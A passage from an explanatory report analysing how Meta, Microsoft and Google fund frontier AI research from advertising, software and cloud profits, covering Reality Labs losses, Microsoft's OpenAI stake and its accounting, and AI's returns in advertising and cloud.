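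| 2024 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 20% |
| 2025 | 102.5 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 19% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 67.4 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 19% |

Reality Labs lost about $101 billion over the whole period, on sales of less than $14 billion. TechSpot's total of $88 billion is lower because it starts in late 2020 and ends in mid-2026. Sales were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, but the yearly loss almost doubled. A company that relied on headset sales would have run out of money or investors long before.

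In 2022, Family of Apps profit fell by a quarter and many shareholders demanded cuts, yet Reality Labs' loss rose by a third. The oil companies Lamont studied had done the opposite when oil prices fell in 1986. Meta still had plenty of cash, which fits Schnure's view that a bad year matters less to a parent that isn't short of money.

After Reality Labs lost $6.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, Meta eventually cut hundreds of jobs there and limited work on its main virtual-reality app, Horizon Worlds, to maintenance. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta will move investment from Reality Labs to AI. Buyers had been scarce for years, so weak demand alone can't explain the timing of the cuts. Zuckerberg now wanted to fund AI more, which is close to what Stein meant by winner-picking.

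The cut to Reality Labs will pay for very little AI. According to 杨, Meta forecasts that the division will lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The saving of $3–4 billion is at most 3% of Meta's planned capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026.

That difference in scale also makes Reality Labs a limited guide to Meta's patience with AI. Its losses never exceeded a third of Family of Apps profit. Meta's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was $85.8 billion, more than the entire profit of Family of Apps and 89% of Meta's operating cash flow. In the third quarter, it exceeded operating cash flow by $2.1 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI research, and most of it buys machines that Meta can use for something else. But one good year of advertising no longer easily covers Meta's spending on AI. Meta stopped buying back shares after spending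 $26.2 billion on them in 2025, and it plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI infrastructure, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*.

Reality Labs may even have made AI harder to fund. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, which rated the shares as undervalued, calls the division a "scarring" misallocation of capital and says it has made investors doubt Meta's judgment on AI.

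The apps also create costs unrelated to either project. On the day Meta published its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Gerut reports. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, it will owe about a quarter of what the Family of Apps earned in 2025.

### What if Meta builds too much?

Zuckerberg has long accepted that Meta may be building more than it needs. He told Bloomberg in July 2024 that there was a meaningful chance many companies were overbuilding. But he said their spending was rational, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. He used the same reasoning in 2025 when he spoke about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars.

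Mark Zuckerberg said on an earnings call in October 2025 that Meta would build computing capacity early enough to be ready for the most optimistic case for superintelligence's arrival. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra capacity to improve its apps and advertising, which he said could profitably use much more computing power. Outside companies were also asking to buy capacity, though Meta had not yet sold any. In the worst case, Meta would slow construction until it was using what it had already built.

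In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare computing capacity (Stanciuc, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, 2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10%, though the plans could still change (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent AI chips to Meta and other customers, each fell more than 10%. About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the business and said it "makes sense" (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

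Anthropic soon emerged as a possible customer. Constantin's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (2026) describes its negotiations with Meta. Anthropic would pay in monthly installments over two years, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*.

A two-year lease worth $10 billion would bring Meta about $1.25 billion a quarter. All of Meta's revenue outside advertising and Reality Labs was less than that in the third quarter, so it had not begun leasing on that scale by the end of September. The full $5 billion a year would be less than 4% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

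It is also unclear how much computing power Meta has to spare. In June 2026 it agreed to buy about 1.6 gigawatts from the data center company Crusoe (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*), nearly as much as OpenAI had in total in 2025. In October Meta still lacked the capacity to offer Muse worldwide. Meta may have spare capacity at some times, or spare machines of some types while it is short of others, but nothing suggests that large numbers of its chips are idle.

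Renting out computing power would protect Meta best if its own AI products failed while other companies' succeeded. If customers were slow to take up AI from every company, Meta would have more machines to rent out just as Anthropic and other labs needed fewer, and the rental price would fall. Meta would then have to use the machines for its own apps or build less. Building less would save cash quickly but leave Meta's lab with less computing power than planned. Weak demand could therefore slow Meta's research too, though later than at a lab that needs AI sales to pay its bills.

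## How does Microsoft pay for its own AI research and for OpenAI's?

Microsoft pays for its own frontier research and for OpenAI's mainly by selling software and computing power to businesses. It trains its own models and has put almost $12 billion into OpenAI since 2019.

In fiscal 2026, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft made an operating profit of $155.2 billion on revenue of $331.8 billion. The table shows the results of its three segments, in billions of dollars, from its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

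| | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue | Share of Microsoft's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | 140.0 | 83.9 | 60% | 54% |
| Intelligent Cloud | 137.8 | 57.0 | 41% | 37% |
| More Personal Computing | 54.1 | 14.4 | 27% | 9% |

Microsoft's Productivity and Business Processes segment sells Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and Teams, as well as most corporate Windows licenses and the professional network LinkedIn. Intelligent Cloud includes Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and software for companies' own servers. More Personal Computing covers Windows licenses for PC makers, Xbox games and advertising on the search engine Bing. Since Microsoft divides Windows between two segments, outsiders can't tell how much Windows earns.

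Office software and the products grouped with it still earned more than half of Microsoft's profit. Intelligent Cloud's revenue grew by 30%, almost twice as fast as theirs, but the direct cost of its services grew by 44%, mainly because of AI infrastructure.

Outsiders can no longer make this comparison for new results. *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft replaced the three segments with two in September 2026. One, Agents and Infra, combines Azure with Microsoft 365 and server software. The other, Devices and Consumer, contains PC makers' Windows licenses, Xbox, and search and advertising.

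In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in September 2026, Agents and Infra had revenue of $76.8 billion and Devices and Consumer had $15.5 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. 杨 (2026), in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, gives the operating profit of Agents and Infra as $40.6 billion, which leaves about $5.3 billion of the company's $45.9 billion for Devices and Consumer. Microsoft now also publishes Azure's quarterly revenue, which Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, puts at $33.2 billion, or 36% of company revenue. Microsoft no longer publishes a separate profit figure for office software.

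### A research bill for every segment

Each of Microsoft's three old segments bears part of the research cost, which is deducted before the segment's profit is reported. The three profits add up exactly to the company's total, so Microsoft has no central line like the one in which Alphabet reports the cost of its general AI models.

Microsoft attributes higher operating expenses in all three of its segments partly to AI staff, data and computing capacity for research, so every segment, including the one that sells Xbox games, helps to pay for AI research.

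Microsoft spent $35.6 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026. That includes AI training, but also engineering on products from Excel to Xbox, so it is an upper limit on spending on AI research. R&D spending grew by 9%, half as fast as revenue, and some of the growth came from write-downs at Xbox. Spending on AI research may have grown faster if Microsoft spent less on other engineering.

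Alphabet and Meta each spent well over $50 billion on research and development in 2025, far more than Microsoft, although their definitions and financial years differ from Microsoft's. One likely reason for the gap is that Microsoft spent years getting its best models from OpenAI, which recorded the cost of developing them in its own accounts.

### What Microsoft gave OpenAI and what it got back

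Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when it committed $1 billion, about a week of Microsoft's operating profit. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and had recently set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. OpenAI had no commercial product until the following year, so customers could not have paid for its research.

Microsoft reportedly added $2 billion to its investment in OpenAI in 2021 and up to $10 billion from January 2023. It has committed $13.0 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 2026.

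The news site *Semafor* reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI consisted of Azure credits rather than cash. The credits let OpenAI use Microsoft's machines without paying for them. Suppose Microsoft grants $100 million of credits for machines that cost it $60 million to own and run. Microsoft spends only $60 million, and it gives up the other $40 million only if another customer would have rented the machines.

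Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology in return for its funding. It licensed the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and later used OpenAI's models in its programming assistant GitHub Copilot, in Bing and in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the rights it needed to carry on without OpenAI.

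OpenAI also agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, about 20% according to press reports. According to leaked figures that the writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $494 million in 2024 and $866 million in the first nine months of 2025 under this agreement. Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

### New terms in 2025 and 2026

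In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025) reports that the restructuring left Microsoft with a 27% stake, worth $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply any new computing power OpenAI needed.

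The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. Some other terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. For example, PPC Land's *Microsoft Cloud revenue hits $49.1 billion as AI investments accelerate* reports that OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until it reached AGI, or through 2030. OpenAI could therefore have ended these payments by reaching AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have had to confirm it first.

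The companies removed that uncertainty in April 2026. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.

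According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI had already made a deal with Amazon in February. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but didn't take legal action. The April terms gave Microsoft more predictable income but allowed rival clouds to sell the same OpenAI models.

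Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, including the revenue share, about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for that quarter.

Microsoft doesn't publish its profit on these sales. At Intelligent Cloud's average margin, $24.1 billion of revenue would produce about $10 billion of operating profit. The true figure could be much lower, because a customer of this size can negotiate low prices and AI servers are expensive. Even at half the average margin, Microsoft would earn back its investment in less than three years.

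OpenAI also has to keep finding the money to pay Microsoft. At the end of June 2026 it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for services already provided, a quarter of the year's revenue. Some delay between billing and payment is normal, but OpenAI pays its bills partly with money from investors. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, which also accounts for much of Azure's backlog. Microsoft's AI sales are therefore weaker evidence of AI adoption than they seem, because they partly depend on how much investors are willing to give OpenAI.

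### How OpenAI's losses reach Microsoft's profit

Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI but doesn't control it. Accountants generally use the equity method for such stakes. The investor records its stake at cost, then adds its share of the other company's profits and subtracts its share of the losses. If Microsoft bought a quarter of a company for $10 billion and the company then lost $4 billion, Microsoft would report a $1 billion loss and reduce the recorded value of its stake to $9 billion, without paying out any cash.

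For the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion under standard American accounting rules (GAAP). Without OpenAI it would have been $30.8 billion, so OpenAI reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion, about six times as much as a year earlier.

Microsoft's $3.1 billion quarterly loss on OpenAI is the amount after tax savings. In fiscal 2025 those savings were 24% of Microsoft's OpenAI losses. At the same rate, the quarter's loss before tax was about $4.1 billion. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27% stake gives an estimate of about $15 billion for OpenAI's own loss in the quarter. Many commentators used the after-tax figure, which gives about $11.5 billion.

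The 27% stake may also be the wrong figure to use, because it dates from a restructuring that closed after the quarter ended. Microsoft held 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. Dividing $4.1 billion by that share gives about $12.5 billion.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profit or loss might not match its ownership percentage, because Microsoft uses a version of the equity method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each quarter, it calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI closed and distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's accounts. The change in that amount is Microsoft's profit or loss on the investment. The result depends on who would be paid first, as well as on how much of the company each investor owns.

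Suppose an investor has a right to the first $10 billion of a company's net assets and a quarter of the rest. If net assets fall from $18 billion to $14 billion, the investor's claim falls from $12 billion to $11 billion, a quarter of the loss. If they fall from $10 billion to $6 billion, the investor bears the whole loss. These terms are invented, but they show why no one can work out OpenAI's loss by simple division. Microsoft may also record the results of such investments up to three months late, so some of the loss may belong to an earlier quarter.

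OpenAI almost certainly lost more than $4 billion, since Microsoft is unlikely to have borne the whole loss, and $12 billion or more is plausible. A loss that large could include accounting charges as well as spending beyond revenue. *The Information* reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 but used only $2.5 billion of cash. More than half of that loss came from a change in the estimated value of investors' rights to convert their money into shares.

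OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's net income soon reversed. The table shows Microsoft's net income in billions of dollars, both as reported and excluding this effect.

| Quarter ending | Reported net income | Without OpenAI | Effect of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 27.7 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| December 2025 | 38.5 | 30.9 | +7.6 |
| March 2026 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| June 2026 | 35.8 | 35.3 | +0.5 |
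| September 2026 | 36.6 | 36.4 | +0.2 |

Microsoft attributes most of the year's gain from OpenAI to dilution in the restructuring, so the $7.6 billion gain in the December quarter (Microsoft, 2026) doesn't mean that OpenAI had become profitable. When a company sells new shares, existing investors own a smaller percentage of it, but the company has more money. For example, an investor with 30% of a company that has net assets of $10 billion has a claim on $3 billion. If others put in $40 billion and the investor's share falls to 25%, its claim rises to $12.5 billion, and it records a gain of $9.5 billion without selling anything.

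The small effects in 2026 don't show that OpenAI had stopped losing money either. As OpenAI raised more money, Microsoft's stake fell to about 25% by June, and further dilution gains could have offset large losses.

The OpenAI losses in Microsoft's accounts don't measure what its stake is worth. Between July 2023 and September 2025, Microsoft deducted roughly $10 billion of OpenAI's losses from its pre-tax profits, an amount equal to most of what it had invested. A month later, OpenAI's restructuring valued Microsoft's stake at $135 billion. In June 2026, Microsoft still recorded all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at a total of $12.0 billion.

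The gains a company reports on an AI investment depend heavily on the accounting method. Alphabet has reported very large gains on its stake in Anthropic because it raises the stake's recorded value when new investors pay a higher price. Microsoft accounts for its much smaller Anthropic investment separately from its investment in OpenAI, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic investment in the June quarter (Microsoft, 2026). In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing power.

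### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has had a research division since 1991, but its current effort to build large models began in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection AI. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI.

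In August 2025 the division released MAI-1-preview, the first general language model it had trained from start to finish, though other teams at Microsoft had trained language models before. The division trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors, when some competitors were using more than 100,000. The model entered in thirteenth place for text in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Microsoft planned to use it for some tasks in Copilot, but it wasn't a replacement for OpenAI's best models.

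Suleyman said Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing AGI alone and had limited how much computation it could use to train a model. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The following month, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team to work on what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under human control. He named medical diagnosis as an early goal.

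In March 2026 Nadella put another executive in charge of Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. In early April Microsoft began selling developers three of its models: MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text; MAI-Voice-1, which generates speech; and MAI-Image-2, which generates pictures. These specialized models could replace ones that Microsoft would otherwise buy, but they didn't compete with the general models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

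Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that Microsoft wanted "true self-sufficiency" in AI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, and since April 2026 Microsoft's competitors have been able to offer the same models. Microsoft and OpenAI sell to many of the same customers, and Microsoft has listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report since 2024. Having its own credible model would strengthen Microsoft's position in the next negotiation, even if it rarely used the model.

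Microsoft also has a financial reason to develop models that are less capable than OpenAI's. By October 2025, it counted 900 million monthly users of AI features in its products. Many of their requests are routine, and a smaller model that can handle those cheaply could save more than it costs to train. These savings don't explain a team devoted to superintelligence, which would need far more computing power and would compete for it with Azure's customers and Microsoft's own products.

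### Which route is a subsidy?

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI began much like a subsidy. In 2019 Microsoft was making large profits from Windows, office software and servers, and it paid for research that had almost no customers. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft's older businesses would have easily covered the loss. In fiscal 2026, the Productivity and Business Processes segment took less than two months to earn as much as the entire $11.9 billion.

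But an investment is a cross-subsidy only if it also earns less than it costs, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has probably earned much more. At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft's stake was worth about eleven times what it had paid. The investment has also brought Microsoft revenue-share payments, Azure sales and the models behind Copilot, which had more than 30 million paid seats by mid-2026.

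Most of that gain is unrealized, and Microsoft probably couldn't sell a quarter of OpenAI without lowering the price. But the $135 billion stake could lose nine tenths of its value and still be worth more than Microsoft paid.

The larger risk is now in the data centers. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, about twenty times what Microsoft has invested in the company, and Microsoft has to pay for much of the equipment before OpenAI uses it. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers or cover the cost from its other profits, and the arrangement could become a subsidy.

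Microsoft can still afford much of this spending. Its businesses generated $182.9 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, more than the $139.5 billion it spent on all investments, including data centers. Dividends, share buybacks and other financing took another $52.5 billion, so its cash fell. It sold bonds in October 2026.

Microsoft's own models are a better example of a cross-subsidy. Microsoft reports no separate revenue for them, and the early ones were too specialized or too far behind the leading models to have brought in much. Every segment helps pay for them, and office software earns the largest profit. Their cost is unknown, but savings from replacing OpenAI's models could eventually cover it. Until then, Microsoft can fund the team without waiting for customers, as it once did for OpenAI.

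## Is it still a subsidy if AI makes the advertising and cloud businesses more profitable?

Advertising money spent on AI research is a subsidy only if the research doesn't earn it back. AI can earn money for Google, Meta and Microsoft in ways that never appear as "AI revenue". A better model may attract subscribers, but it may also help Instagram choose advertisements or keep people from leaving Google Search for ChatGPT. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on which of four returns you count.

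| Return on AI spending | Who pays | Does it need a frontier model? | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling models and assistants | People and firms that use AI | Often | Among other software and cloud sales |
| Renting out chips | AI labs and other firms | No, though the customer may be building one | Cloud revenue |
| Better advertising and search | Advertisers | Rarely for choosing advertisements, more often for answering searches | Advertising revenue |
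| Protecting older businesses | Customers who would otherwise have left | Usually one close to the frontier | Nowhere |

### What customers pay for AI itself

Microsoft comes closest to publishing its direct AI sales. In April 2026 it put its AI business at more than $37 billion a year, up 123%, but it gave no new total in July. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that Bloomberg estimated about $34 billion for fiscal 2026 by assuming that growth had continued at 123%. OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion that year, or roughly 70% of the estimate.

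That leaves about $10 billion from everyone else, or 3% of Microsoft's revenue. This remainder is less certain than the total. If the AI business brought in $38 billion instead, other customers paid $14 billion, or 40% more. Sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest that $10 billion is at least the right order of magnitude. Copilot had 15 million paying users in January 2026, according to The Decoder, and about twice as many by the middle of the year. At the launch price of $30 a month, 30 million users would bring in $10.8 billion a year, though large customers often negotiate discounts.

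Google publishes usage instead of revenue. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that customers' software was sending about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the million.) At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, that would come to $11.6 billion a year. The Alphabet-level loss, mostly from shared AI research, was running at about $23 billion a year in the same quarter. At that price, these sales would cover about half of the loss, before subtracting the cost of the chips and electricity that run the models.

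The estimate leaves out Gemini app subscriptions and the AI features in Google's office software. The app had 950 million monthly users, but Google doesn't publish how many pay. Meta's direct AI sales are too small to affect the comparison.

### Renting out the machines

Cloud computing brings in far more. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth ever, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Gerut reports that Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2%. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

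Not all of this growth comes from new demand for AI. Both companies also sell ordinary storage, databases and security, and Google won business from competitors. The research firm Synergy estimates that Google's share of a $168 billion cloud market grew by three percentage points in a year, while Amazon's fell by the same amount (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

The backlogs are larger still. Rijo puts Alphabet's at $567.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than four years of Google Cloud revenue at the current rate. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier.

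Most of the increase in Microsoft's backlog came in a single quarter. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows it rising from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, after OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then accounted for 45% of the total, or about $281 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the rest had grown by 28% in a year, which is healthy but far slower than the backlog as a whole.

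A backlog is also an estimate. Microsoft (2026) says that calculating it can take "significant judgments", including about whether customers will renegotiate their commitments.

OpenAI also supplies much of Azure's growth. Azure's revenue was about $10.8 billion higher in the September 2026 quarter than a year before, and Bishop reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in that quarter. OpenAI's payments averaged $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 and were presumably lower at the start of that year, so they had risen by at least $4 billion. If Microsoft counts all of this money as Azure revenue, OpenAI accounted for at least 37% of Azure's growth, and sales to everyone else grew by at most 41%, which is still fast. Alphabet has not given a comparable figure for Anthropic.

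Renting out chips can also leave fewer for research. The Decoder reports that Microsoft gives scarce processors first to its own products, then to its researchers, and then to Azure customers. In October 2025 Nadella defended turning some customers away. "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability," he said, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft gives up rental income when it keeps chips for itself, as Google does when its researchers use TPUs.

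### When a cloud company funds its own customer

Critics object that cloud companies are paying for some of their own growth. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* argues that Microsoft has financed part of its own revenue because it is an investor in OpenAI, its largest AI customer.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in an AI lab that has no sales yet. The lab spends 60 cents on the investor's cloud and 40 cents on staff. In the second year, the lab sells $1.50 of AI to its own customers and spends 90 cents of that on the same cloud.

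| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company invests in the lab | $1.00 | – |
| Lab's customers pay the lab | – | $1.50 |
| Lab pays the cloud company | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| Cloud company's cost of serving the lab | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| **Cloud company's profit on the service** | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| **Cloud company's change in cash** | −$0.80 | +$0.30 |

In the first year the cloud company reports 60 cents of new revenue and 20 cents of profit, but it has 80 cents less cash than before. It also owns a stake in the lab. If the lab fails at that point, the stake is worthless and the 80 cents are gone. In the second year the money comes from the lab's customers, and the cloud company's profit is ordinary profit. Over the two years, its own investment supplied 40% of the revenue it earned from the lab.

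Microsoft's own investment accounts for less of its revenue from OpenAI than critics suggest. Microsoft has put $11.9 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and received $34.1 billion in revenue from it in the 15 months to September 2026. Even if all $11.9 billion had come back as revenue in those 15 months, it would make up 35% of the total. The true share must be much lower, because OpenAI received most of the money earlier.

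The stronger objection is that AI revenue can come from investors' money. According to The Next Web, Ed Zitron argues that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is what OpenAI pays it for computing. When OpenAI pays with another investor's money, Microsoft earns real income, but the payment shows only that someone expects AI customers to come.

Google could owe more of its growth to its own investments, because its recent investments are much larger. Suppose all of the $22.1 billion that Alphabet spent on private stakes and similar investments in the first half of 2026 went to Anthropic, and Anthropic spent 60% of it on Google Cloud over the following year. That would add $3.3 billion a quarter, about a fifth of the $15.5 billion increase in Google Cloud's quarterly revenue. The share would be lower because some of the money went elsewhere, but it would be higher if Anthropic spent its part faster.

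Google also supports demand for its chips in other ways. Rijo reports that $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, or 3%, comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Alphabet has also made $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. These cost Alphabet little unless the other companies can't pay.

There is good evidence of customers beyond this circle. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says that more than 100 significant customers use its TPUs, including banks, other financial firms and AI labs. In the 12 months to September 2026, more than 2,600 customers each used at least 100 billion tokens, up from about 2,000 three months earlier. Customers who were already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending. Pichai said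 in July that existing cloud customers were spending over 50% more than they had committed to, and that Google couldn't supply all the computing power customers wanted.

But a token count doesn't show how much revenue comes from ordinary firms. At $1 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $100,000. If 2,600 customers each used that minimum, they would pay $260 million a year, less than 1% of what Google Cloud earned in one quarter. Google Cloud's largest customers matter far more to its revenue, but Alphabet doesn't publish how much of it comes from them.

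### How better models raise advertising revenue

Meta and Google have used machine learning to choose advertisements since long before ChatGPT. When someone opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to pick from millions of advertisements. One system narrows them to a few thousand. Others then estimate how likely the person is to click on each one or buy something. Meta multiplies that probability by what the advertiser will pay for the result, adjusts for each advertisement's quality, and shows the one with the highest score.

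Suppose a shop will pay $20 for a sale, and a person on Meta has a 0.5% chance of buying after seeing its advertisement. Showing that person the advertisement is worth 10 cents to the shop. If a better model finds someone with a 0.525% chance, the same space is worth 10.5 cents, or 5% more. But Meta's revenue may not rise by 5%. A shop with a fixed monthly budget gets the sales it can afford sooner, and Meta gains only when that shop raises its budget or another shop buys the space.

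These prediction models improve with size, as language models do. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta reported in 2024 that their recommendation models kept improving with more computing power, up to about the scale of GPT-3. A version with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) raised one measure of user engagement by 12.4% in an online test.

In 2025 Meta introduced the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, which it trained on thousands of graphics processors. GEM is too large to score every advertisement, so Meta uses it to train the smaller models that do. Meta credited it with raising conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, improvements to GEM and a related model raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 3.5% and conversions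 on Instagram by more than 1%. Meta has not published the designs of the tests behind these figures.

Daniel Jiang and other Meta researchers published an experiment on a tool that writes advertisements. They randomly gave some of about 35,000 American advertisers a language model trained on which past advertisements people had clicked. The rest kept Meta's existing writing tool. Over ten weeks in early 2024, advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per time their advertisements were shown. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference, but the researchers did not measure sales or Meta's revenue.

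Google has published less detail about its gains. It has told advertisers that AI Max, a tool that matches their ads to more searches and adapts the text, typically brings 14% more conversions at a similar cost per conversion. Google cites internal data and doesn't describe the test. Google also commissioned an analysis from the measurement company Nielsen, which found that AI-run video campaigns on YouTube earned advertisers 17% more per dollar spent than manual ones. Nielsen compared past campaigns statistically and didn't assign advertisers at random, so the advertisers who chose AI may have differed in other ways.

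Pichai says that AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, leads people to search more overall, but he gave no figure or comparison group. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, also linked a 19% rise in search revenue to Google's AI features. Total revenue doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026, clicks on Google's search and similar advertisements rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%. Better AI, a stronger economy or more advertising space could explain either change.

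Meta earned $196.2 billion from advertising in 2025, so even a lasting 3% increase would bring in $5.9 billion a year. It plans to spend roughly $140 billion on capital projects in 2026. To recover that over five years, it would need an extra $28 billion a year, or 14% of its 2025 revenue, before running costs. Its revenue grew by about $41 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but no one outside Meta can tell how much of that came from AI.

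A company can earn this return without the strongest general model. A model that ranks advertisements has to respond almost instantly, billions of times a day, at a tiny cost each time. It learns from records of what people watched, clicked and bought, which Meta has and most AI labs don't. Being able to prove theorems or write software would add little. The language model in Jiang's experiment had 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model even then.

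Frontier research helps advertising indirectly. GEM uses methods first developed for language models, and general models can help identify what a video is about. But Meta could use published methods without running a lab that pursues superintelligence. If AI raises Meta's advertising revenue, that is a good reason to buy chips for ranking advertisements, but much weaker evidence that Meta Superintelligence Labs earns back what it costs.

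### Keeping customers from leaving

A company can also gain from AI without growing, if it would otherwise have shrunk. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in Google's antitrust case that searches in the Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time. Cue attributed the drop to people using AI instead. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

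Google Services made a profit of $139.4 billion in 2025. If Google's AI kept a tenth of that profit from moving to competitors, it saved $13.9 billion, equal to most of the $16.8 billion Alphabet-level loss. No one can check such a figure, because what Google would have earned without AI can't be observed, so a company can use the same argument to justify almost any amount of spending.

Protecting the existing business does depend on having a strong general model, since people can easily compare Google's answers with ChatGPT's. Google may not need the best model, only one good enough that few people bother to switch. The argument also depends on people using rival products such as ChatGPT, since Google otherwise has little to defend against. When several companies spend to protect themselves from one another, much of the spending cancels out. Each would lose customers if it stopped alone,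 but together they may earn no more than before.

### Does AI now pay its way?

Each company's results partly support two readings of these figures. The first is that AI now largely pays for itself, so money for research comes from customers and would fall if uptake were slow. The second is that AI sales are still too small to cover the spending, and profits from older businesses make up the difference.

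| | AI pays its way | Older profits carry it |
|---|---|---|
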